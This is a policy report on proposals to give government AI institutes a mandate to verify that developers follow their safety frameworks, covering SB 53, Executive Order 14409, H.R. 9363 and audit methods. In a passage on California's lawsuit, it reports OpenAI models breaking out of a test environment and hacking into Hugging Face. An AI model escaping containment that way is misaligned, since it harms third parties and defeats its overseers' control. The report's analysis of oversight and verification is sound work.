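# Proposals to give government AI institutes a mandate to verify that developers follow their safety frameworks

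## Safety frameworks, government institutes and what the law requires now

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its most advanced models, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test these companies' models by agreement, but neither country's law makes the institutes responsible for checking whether a company follows its own framework. Legislators, think tanks and some of the companies have proposed giving a public body, or private organisations licensed by the government, a mandate to verify this, meaning both a duty to check and the legal power to do so.

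### What a framework commits a developer to

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, OpenAI defines a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, High includes automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

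OpenAI's commitments depend on a model's risk level. It promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and for a Critical model it wants safeguards in place during development too. Staff run automated tests, follow up with slower expert work where the scores warrant it, and write up the results. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews these and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

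A threshold determination is a finding that a model has or has not reached one of these levels. It is more a judgement than a measurement, because test scores are only proxies for what a model would let someone do in the world. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections in its framework because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

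In both cases the developer erred on the side of caution. An error in the other direction would be much harder for outsiders to see, because published reports give a conclusion and selected scores but usually include little about how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability or who inside the company disagreed. A developer that finds its model below the threshold also avoids the cost and delay of the safeguards.

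### The two institutes and their voluntary access

The US Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, to test them and give the companies feedback. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national-security testing and voluntary standards.

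It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, an executive order of late September told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications, which probably explains the change. The bills and most of the commentary still use CAISI.

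The centre has no statute of its own. A bill from Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June 2026. Because a Commerce Secretary created the centre, another can presumably rename, redirect or close it until Congress passes such a law.

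The past year suggests how exposed that leaves the centre. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story, reports that the centre, which has $10 million a year, hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since filled in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models operate, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had more recently asked staff to report to it informally, but they spoke anonymously, so this point is weaker than the rest.

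Britain's institute is larger and more stable, but its legal position is much the same. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test new models. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament lets it demand a model or an internal document, or delay a release, so companies decide what to show it and when.

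The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but it reversed course in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a Reuters item. Reuters was relaying a single newspaper's account, and spokespeople for Trump and the two companies had not responded to its request for comment. If the account is right, a request from the US government was enough to put Britain's early access in doubt, even though neither the institute nor the developers wanted that.

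### The executive order of June 2026

The main federal step on testing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against hacking. Section 3 deals with new models and gave the Treasury, the War Department and Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things.

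One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary scheme under which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

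The administration gave up very little with that disclaimer. A June analysis at Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have imposed a permit system anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one. The administration would need an existing legal power or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly stop an attempt made without either.

The order does almost nothing to verify that developers follow their safety frameworks, and that is not its stated purpose. The NSA makes its own assessment of a model's hacking ability, but the order assigns no one to check whether the developer's own threshold determination was sound. The benchmarking does not cover biology, chemistry or self-improvement. The order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

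There is dispute over how voluntary the scheme has been in practice. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, saying the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to a de facto licensing regime, created without authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by late June.

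The evidence is stronger in Anthropic's case, where the government used a legal power and the models went offline. OpenAI received a request, and the claim that it felt it could not refuse is an inference from the timing, though it seems a reasonable one given what had just happened to Anthropic.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading the scheme's terms, which the administration finalised in August but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. They were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the scheme covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. But even if he is right about licensing, a power to hold back a model does not establish whether its developer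 follows its safety framework. The government could block a release without reading the developer's safety documents, or approve a model whose developer had ignored them.

### The White House Accord

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord allows for later regulation but consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

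The Accord's first deadlines came out of a 3 December meeting between the signatories and the administration's AI task force, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

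An outside auditor at every leading developer would be new, and the deadlines are short. But each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. The committee measures compliance against the Accord, which is a separate document from the developer's safety framework. No milestone on CNA's list requires the auditor's findings to go to a government body, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

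The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to make recommendations. Its remit includes standards and how companies report breaches. Stan (2026) reported in mid-October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the task force had told developers to report incidents. Counting from then, its recommendations would be due around February 2027.

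### What state law requires

The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, and how it ensures internally that staff follow the document. The developer may revise the framework, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. False or misleading statements about compliance are unlawful. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

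SB 53 turns developers' voluntary promise to follow their safety frameworks into a legal duty, but it gives no one the job of checking that they do. The bill's July 2025 draft would have required independent audits from 2030, and legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in September 2025. The remaining ways a breach might come to light are reports from legally protected whistleblowers, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and comparisons between the developer's own publications. If a developer skipped a test its framework calls for, and there was no incident or employee report, the attorney general would probably never act.

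New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents. The final agreement that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 included a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess these developers. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws that requires recurring audits. They are required annually from 2028, and nobody has carried one out under the law yet.

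The federal and British proposals address a fairly specific gap. CAISI and UK AISI have staff who know how to test frontier models, but they cannot require developers to give them access. California can punish a developer that breaks its framework but has no testers. Neither the federal nor the British government has a body with a duty to establish whether a developer did what its framework commits it to (a compliance check) or whether the framework is good enough to control the risk (an adequacy review). The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, comes closest to having such a mandate.

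### The position in December 2026

As of early December, Congress had enacted no federal mandate to verify safety frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department run an evaluation regime for advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act from Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require NSA review before release, which is voluntary under the June order, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

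The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That could have weakened the only audit requirement already in law. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not signed on to the revision.

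The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. The deadline hardly affects the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft and so cannot lapse. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before then, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies limits on chip exports as the AI measure that Congress may take up in the closing session.

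Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto (290 and 67 if every member votes), and Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. A verification mandate in the next two years would therefore need his signature or many Republican votes. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time Illinois should already have begun its audits.

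## What a government verifier would have to check

Legislators who want an institute to verify safety frameworks could be asking for a compliance check, an adequacy review, or a threshold check, which examines whether the developer's threshold determination was right.

Proposals often use the word "audit" for all of these checks, though the checks require different evidence and skills, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), for example, uses it for an independent evaluation of both the adequacy of a company's risk practices and the company's compliance with its own framework. The FRONTIER Act does separate audits from assessments.

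### The question and the evidence in each check

In a compliance check, the verifier determines whether the developer carried out each commitment in its framework. Most of the evidence is in records, such as dated test logs, the report to the internal safety committee and the release approval. Interviews help establish whether staff followed the written procedure or completed the paperwork afterwards. The verifier can then mark each commitment as met, partly met or not met. The method works badly when a commitment is so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy it.

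To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a verifier would start with the developer's test results. The verifier would also need access to the model itself, ideally without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, to rerun the tests or design new ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company picked. The main danger is that testers give up too early and get a low score from a capable model, and a verifier who repeats their weak test will confirm the mistake.

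A threshold check may also be inconclusive. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence when it treated a new coding model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. A verifier who could answer only "above" or "below" would have had trouble assessing either decision.

An adequacy review is harder still. The reviewer needs the developer's account of how an attack might unfold, the results of attempts to break the safeguards, and expert judgement about what attackers can already do without the model. The review produces a reasoned opinion, usually with recommendations. No agreed standard exists for how much risk is acceptable, so a reviewer and a developer can disagree in good faith, and records can't settle the disagreement. Without a standard, a reviewer may also fall back on whatever the rest of the industry does.

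Courts may end up considering adequacy after the fact. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which the state can presumably argue without proving that OpenAI broke its own framework.

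### A worked example

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 12 of the 20 hacking tasks in a named test. The developer reports that its new model solved 10 and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The public would see the same report in each of the cases below.

| | Proper test, sensible threshold | Too little effort in testing | Proper test, threshold too high |
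|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Developer complied | Depends on how precisely the framework describes the test | Developer complied |
| Threshold check | About 10 tasks, below the threshold | 13 or 14 tasks, above the threshold | About 10 tasks, below the threshold |
| Adequacy review | No serious fault | Framework should state how hard to test | A model that solves 10 is already dangerous |

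Testing effort matters because a model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose the model always solves nine of the tasks and solves another five on about one attempt in five. If the testers allow one attempt per task, it will solve about ten. If they allow ten attempts and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving each of those five rises to 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, and the expected total is between 13 and 14. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so the higher figure is a better measure of the danger.

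Whether a compliance check would catch this depends on the framework's wording. If the framework requires ten attempts per task, the logs will show the breach. If it requires the developer only to run the test, the developer has complied, even though it releases the model with the wrong safeguards.

In the last column, the logs are in order and a rerun gives the same score, but the threshold of 12 tasks is too high, perhaps because the ten tasks the model can solve are enough to break into a small hospital's network. Only an adequacy reviewer has reason to question that threshold.

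Retesting can also fail to reveal that a developer never ran a test. If the developer guessed the score, a rerun might happen to match it, and nobody would find out without asking for the logs. Most of CAISI's and UK AISI's experience is in testing models, so a mandate that relied on their existing skills would leave this problem unsolved.

### How a compliance check would work in practice

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe in detail how to carry out a compliance check. They focus on voluntary reviews that a company commissions, though they think much of the analysis may also apply to compulsory ones. The paper proposes a design based mostly on evidence from accounting, cybersecurity and other industries, and has no results from an actual review of a safety framework.

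Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. They rate the accounting firms highly on everything except knowledge of AI. The evaluation firms have that knowledge but have never done compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company that wants a fairly ambitious review hire an accounting firm and have it subcontract to an evaluation firm. They do not consider government institutes, but on their criteria an institute would probably look most like an evaluation firm, knowledgeable about models but new to compliance work. This matters when deciding who should employ the checkers.

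They sort the possible evidence into four tiers:

- Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, help to establish whether the relevant processes exist.
- Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walking through a process with the people who run it, reveal what happens day to day.
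- Technical sources include evaluation results, system logs and access to the model.

Each tier gives the reviewer more confidence and exposes more of the company's secrets. A first, minimal review could rely on structural sources alone, but Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that it would give little assurance of actual compliance. Even full access currently gives limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

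A reviewer could grade compliance in three ways. The cheapest is to take each commitment as written and mark it pass or fail, or on a short scale. Second, the company or a contractor can break each commitment into specific controls, and the reviewer can check whether a random sample of them is in place. If the commitment is to keep a model's safety case (the documented argument that it is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. Third, the reviewer can rate each process on a maturity scale from improvised to fully optimised, but Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

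Disclosure options range from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report with planned fixes. Homewood and colleagues' most ambitious version has a public summary and a fuller confidential report for government bodies and other key parties. They also describe how a company might respond to a bad result. It could carry on regardless, or delay certain releases or training until it complies in key areas or in all of them. The company could choose the key areas itself and act only on findings it agrees with. A legislator would probably not want to give companies that much discretion.

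Reviews could be occasional, at fixed intervals, or triggered by events such as a release. Homewood and colleagues favour an annual review for companies that want to go beyond the minimum. That looks slow, since OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and an annual review might not have covered any of them until long after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring.

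Homewood and colleagues acknowledge several problems with these reviews. Reviewers can leak secrets, and the paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take staff time and fees, which smaller developers may struggle to afford. Reviewers may mistakenly fault a company that has kept its commitments, or clear one that has broken them because they want to keep it as a client. Staff may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or because a delayed release would cost everyone money.

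A government verifier would not depend on the developer for business, which removes one source of error. But it might make self-censorship worse, because the developer's staff and lawyers have more reason to be guarded when a finding could lead to a fine. Homewood and colleagues raise a similar worry about sharing detailed results with bodies close to regulators.

### Why vague commitments defeat the check

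The remaining problem on their list is that many commitments are too vague to measure. One such commitment has already been disputed. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only if the cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed the model lacked.

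Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical commentary, adds that OpenAI acknowledged having no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, even a verifier with every internal record would have had to decide what the sentence meant and then, if it accepted OpenAI's reading, determine without a reliable test whether the threshold had been met. In July Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard.

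A specific commitment is much easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May 2026, provides for rating each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project searched the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra and said none gave these ratings, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article relaying Fortune. OpenAI disputes the group's reading and says its older *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach. Outsiders can see whether the ratings appear in public documents, but checking whether OpenAI assigned them internally would take someone who can ask for its records.

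Safety frameworks across the industry are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and marked down phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, governance, then two more reviewed the results.

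Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing text on every criterion.

| Area | What the criteria cover | Median | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
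| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

No developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them. A reviewer judging adequacy therefore has no such standard to apply from the company's own documents. G42, an Emirati company, committed to annual external audits of compliance. Anthropic committed to roughly annual external reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

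Some companies weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial speed-up in AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. A verifier checking compliance with the new versions would find fewer breaches even if the companies' conduct had become worse.

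Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, so a careful developer that publishes little can score worse than a careless one with a good document. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, scoring involves judgement, and a framework could earn high marks with a threshold in the wrong place. The results also predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Still, readers can confirm the finding that matters most here, that much of the frameworks' wording is discretionary, from the published quotations.

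California's law does little to prevent vague frameworks and may encourage them. A company can cover every topic the statute requires in a few general sentences. Bullock argues that xAI complies this way, with a "barebones" framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Because a developer can also face penalties for breaking its own commitments, its lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

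### Minimum content set by regulation

Bullock proposes letting a federal agency set minimum standards for what frameworks contain. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and of the reports that accompany new models. In the worked example, a rule could require the framework to specify the test, the number of attempts, the score that triggers stronger safeguards and the safeguards themselves, so that the compliance check would catch the low-effort test.

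Homewood and colleagues suggest similar drafting for companies that want to fix their own frameworks. A developer that says it "may" consult outside experts could instead state the conditions under which it will. Stelling and colleagues' figures suggest that a regulator could draw on existing provisions, particularly for governance, where the best ones together score 75%. It would have much less to draw on for risk analysis, where they score 39%, because nobody has yet written good provisions for the hard parts.

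Setting rules for the minimum content of frameworks still carries two risks. If the regulator fixes a number too early, developers may keep testing to it after the danger has shifted to something it doesn't measure. A precise framework can also be a bad one, as with the threshold of 12 tasks, so minimum-content rules make compliance checks more useful but don't replace adequacy reviews.

The remedy also depends on the agency wanting to use the power. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has been sceptical of AI safety concerns and that the department might not make this a priority. He would still pass such a provision so that the legal power exists if the politics change, but he would preempt less state law than the draft did. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services some rulemaking authority that could serve the same purpose sooner, but he doubts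 that a state financial regulator could oversee Californian software companies as rigorously as Commerce could.

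## US bills that would make the institute a permanent but voluntary evaluator

Congress has so far been keener to keep CAISI open than to give it power over developers. In 2024 and 2026, members of both parties introduced bills to give the centre, which was created by executive decision, a basis in statute. If a statute required the Commerce Department to run the centre, only another statute could abolish it.

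At a hearing early in 2026, Obernolte argued for making the centre permanent. He called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to start its own agency and wanted a body with a long-term mission, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Congress can decide how much power to give the centre in statute, but the two main codification bills of 2026 would leave it dependent on what developers agree to show it.

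### The centre that H.R. 9363 would create

Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further than the other bills since its introduction on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), to which members added three amendments.

The bill would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, and three months to appoint its director. It sets no term of office and does not limit the Secretary's power to dismiss the director. The Secretary may also study whether the centre should become a separate agency of the department and recommend changes to its authority, which is the bill's only provision for considering stronger powers.

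The director would have to set up a process for developers outside "foreign adversary" countries to sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified testing. The tests would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Within 180 days, the centre would have to define which systems count as "covered", in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency.

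The centre would have a separate duty to evaluate covered systems from American and adversary developers, and any other system the director considers relevant. This duty has no stated consent requirement, so the centre could presumably test any model that the public can use or download. CAISI has already compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. The centre would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off.

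The duty closest to a compliance check is in subsection (c)(1)(E). The centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards, guidelines and best practices for testing and securing AI systems, and would then assess whether developers are voluntarily adopting them. That assessment would cover adoption of NIST's guidance rather than compliance with developers' own safety frameworks, and a company could do one without the other. NIST could narrow the gap by publishing a guideline on how developers should write and follow frameworks, and the centre could then report on who had adopted it. The bill neither requires nor prevents this.

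The director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to, and any release must follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as practicable. The director can also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, so senior officials could learn of a worrying result without the public hearing of it.

Subsection (g) denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Under subsection (k), the whole section expires five years after enactment, so the centre would not be truly permanent. It would be protected from a hostile Secretary until then, but afterwards it would need a new act of Congress or would again depend on the department's goodwill.

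### The bar on using shared information to regulate

Subsection (e) would exempt any information a developer gives the director under the bill from freedom-of-information requests. The centre could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such covered entity related to such information".

This clause could limit how evidence from framework verification is used. Suppose a developer gives the centre internal test logs showing that it skipped a test its framework requires, which in California is a breach of SB 53. The state attorney general probably could not use those logs against the company, at least if a lawsuit counts as regulating it. The bill does not define "regulate". It also does not address whether the attorney general could use the same logs if they came from a whistleblower or a subpoena.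 A court might well allow that, but the developer would have grounds to object.

The 16 June draft of the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) left less room for such arguments. It said that nothing in the section could be read to modify any existing requirement to report information to a federal or state body. The substitute dropped this rule. The committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", so members may not have intended a substantive change.

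The bar would also bind federal agencies, which is in tension with one of Obernolte's reasons for codifying the centre. He told the hearing that CAISI's evaluations were essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Under his bill, those agencies could use the centre's test methods but could not act against a company based on what it had shared. Had the bill been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have challenged the export controls on Mythos and Fable if Commerce had based them on information from voluntary testing.

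The drafters presumably want companies to share information freely, and companies have a reason to hold back if they expect their disclosures to be used as evidence against them. But a verifier needs findings that someone can act on.

### What the centre could establish about a framework

In the worked example's hacking test, the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that solves at least 12 of 20 tasks, and the developer reports a score of 10.

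The centre would first need access. If the developer signs an agreement, staff can test the model before release, perhaps with its safeguards off, on the agreement's terms. If the developer declines, staff can test the public version after release. That version may refuse the hacking tasks, in which case a low score would show little about what the underlying model can do.

With good access, the centre could run its own test and allow ten attempts per task instead of one. Suppose the model then solves 14 tasks. Because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, staff could compare this result with the stated threshold and conclude that the model is above it. This threshold check would be useful because it would contradict the developer's own determination with independent evidence.

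The institute's evaluators still could not say whether the developer had followed its framework. They would need to know how many attempts the framework or the developer's internal procedures called for, which version of the model the developer tested, and what the safety committee saw before approving the release. The logs and committee papers would show this, but the developer can refuse to hand them over.

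The institute could partly review whether a framework is adequate. If its experts think a model that solves ten tasks can already break into a small hospital's network, the bill's duty to measure national-security risks seems broad enough for them to report that, which would amount to criticising the developer's threshold. They would know much less about whether the developer's safeguards work in practice, unless the developer showed them.

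The director may publish evaluations, and the score of 14 is the centre's own finding. But the consent rule covers information that a company "shared with or provided to" the director, and the bill does not settle whether a score obtained from a model that the company provided in confidence is the company's information or the government's. A cautious agency would probably ask the company before publishing. The voluntary agreement might also restrict publication.

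Even a published score would not oblige the developer to do anything. The developer could dispute the method or release the model with ordinary safeguards, and the centre could not stop it. The main legal consequence might be an investigation by California's attorney general in response to the score. The company would probably then argue that the score derives from shared information and that the state may not use it.

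### The votes in committee and the Senate bill

The House Science Committee reported H.R. 9363 to the House by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Members adopted three changes by voice vote, according to the committee. One, from Rep. Bill Foster, covers standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Another, from Rep. Valerie Foushee, adds research into explaining how models work.

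Rep. George Whitesides's amendment would have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. It is probably the most relevant of the three to safety frameworks, because OpenAI's framework covers AI self-improvement and the June executive order's benchmarking does not. Assessing trends is still quite different from testing whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Foushee withdrew an amendment on child-safety assessments, and Obernolte withdrew two on money and hiring. The bill had no floor vote scheduled when Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, listed it in August. It will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January.

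The Senate has no identical companion bill. The nearest equivalent is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced on 26 February 2026. It would place a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation" in NIST, with a mission to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The centre could assess systems itself, but only with information that is public or voluntarily provided.

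The Senate version therefore focuses more on writing guidance than the House version, which centres on national-security testing. Its functions include cataloguing existing tests and checking how well they work, supporting attempts to break systems, and producing resources so that other agencies can run their own evaluations. All of these would help a verifier of safety frameworks, but none involves checking whether a particular developer kept its commitments. The Commerce Committee had not marked up the bill by April, according to The Lobby News' *S. 3952*, and Policy Soup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* showed it still in committee in July.

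### The attempts of 2024

Both bills have predecessors from the previous Congress, and the Senate predecessor got further than S. 3952 had by July. That earlier Future of AI Innovation Act, whose sponsors included Cantwell and Young, would have authorised what was then the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, but it never became law. When the senators reintroduced it, Sen. Todd Young's office (2026) said the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute.

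The AI Advancement and Reliability Act was introduced in the House on 9 September 2024. Two days later, the Science Committee approved it along with eight other AI bills (Axios, 2024). Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* records no further action, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

Its official title called for a centre to ensure American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. H.R. 9363 has nearly the same title without those words. The change fits the administration's renaming of the institute, and it may have made the bill easier for Republicans to support. Committees in both chambers have approved a codification bill at least once with little visible opposition, but neither chamber had passed one by the end of the available records for those bills. This suggests that codification is uncontroversial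 but has rarely been urgent enough to get floor time.

The next Congress may treat it differently. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally be in line to chair the committee once her party takes the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Whitesides is to co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to help write AI bills.

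### The case for a voluntary evaluator and the case against

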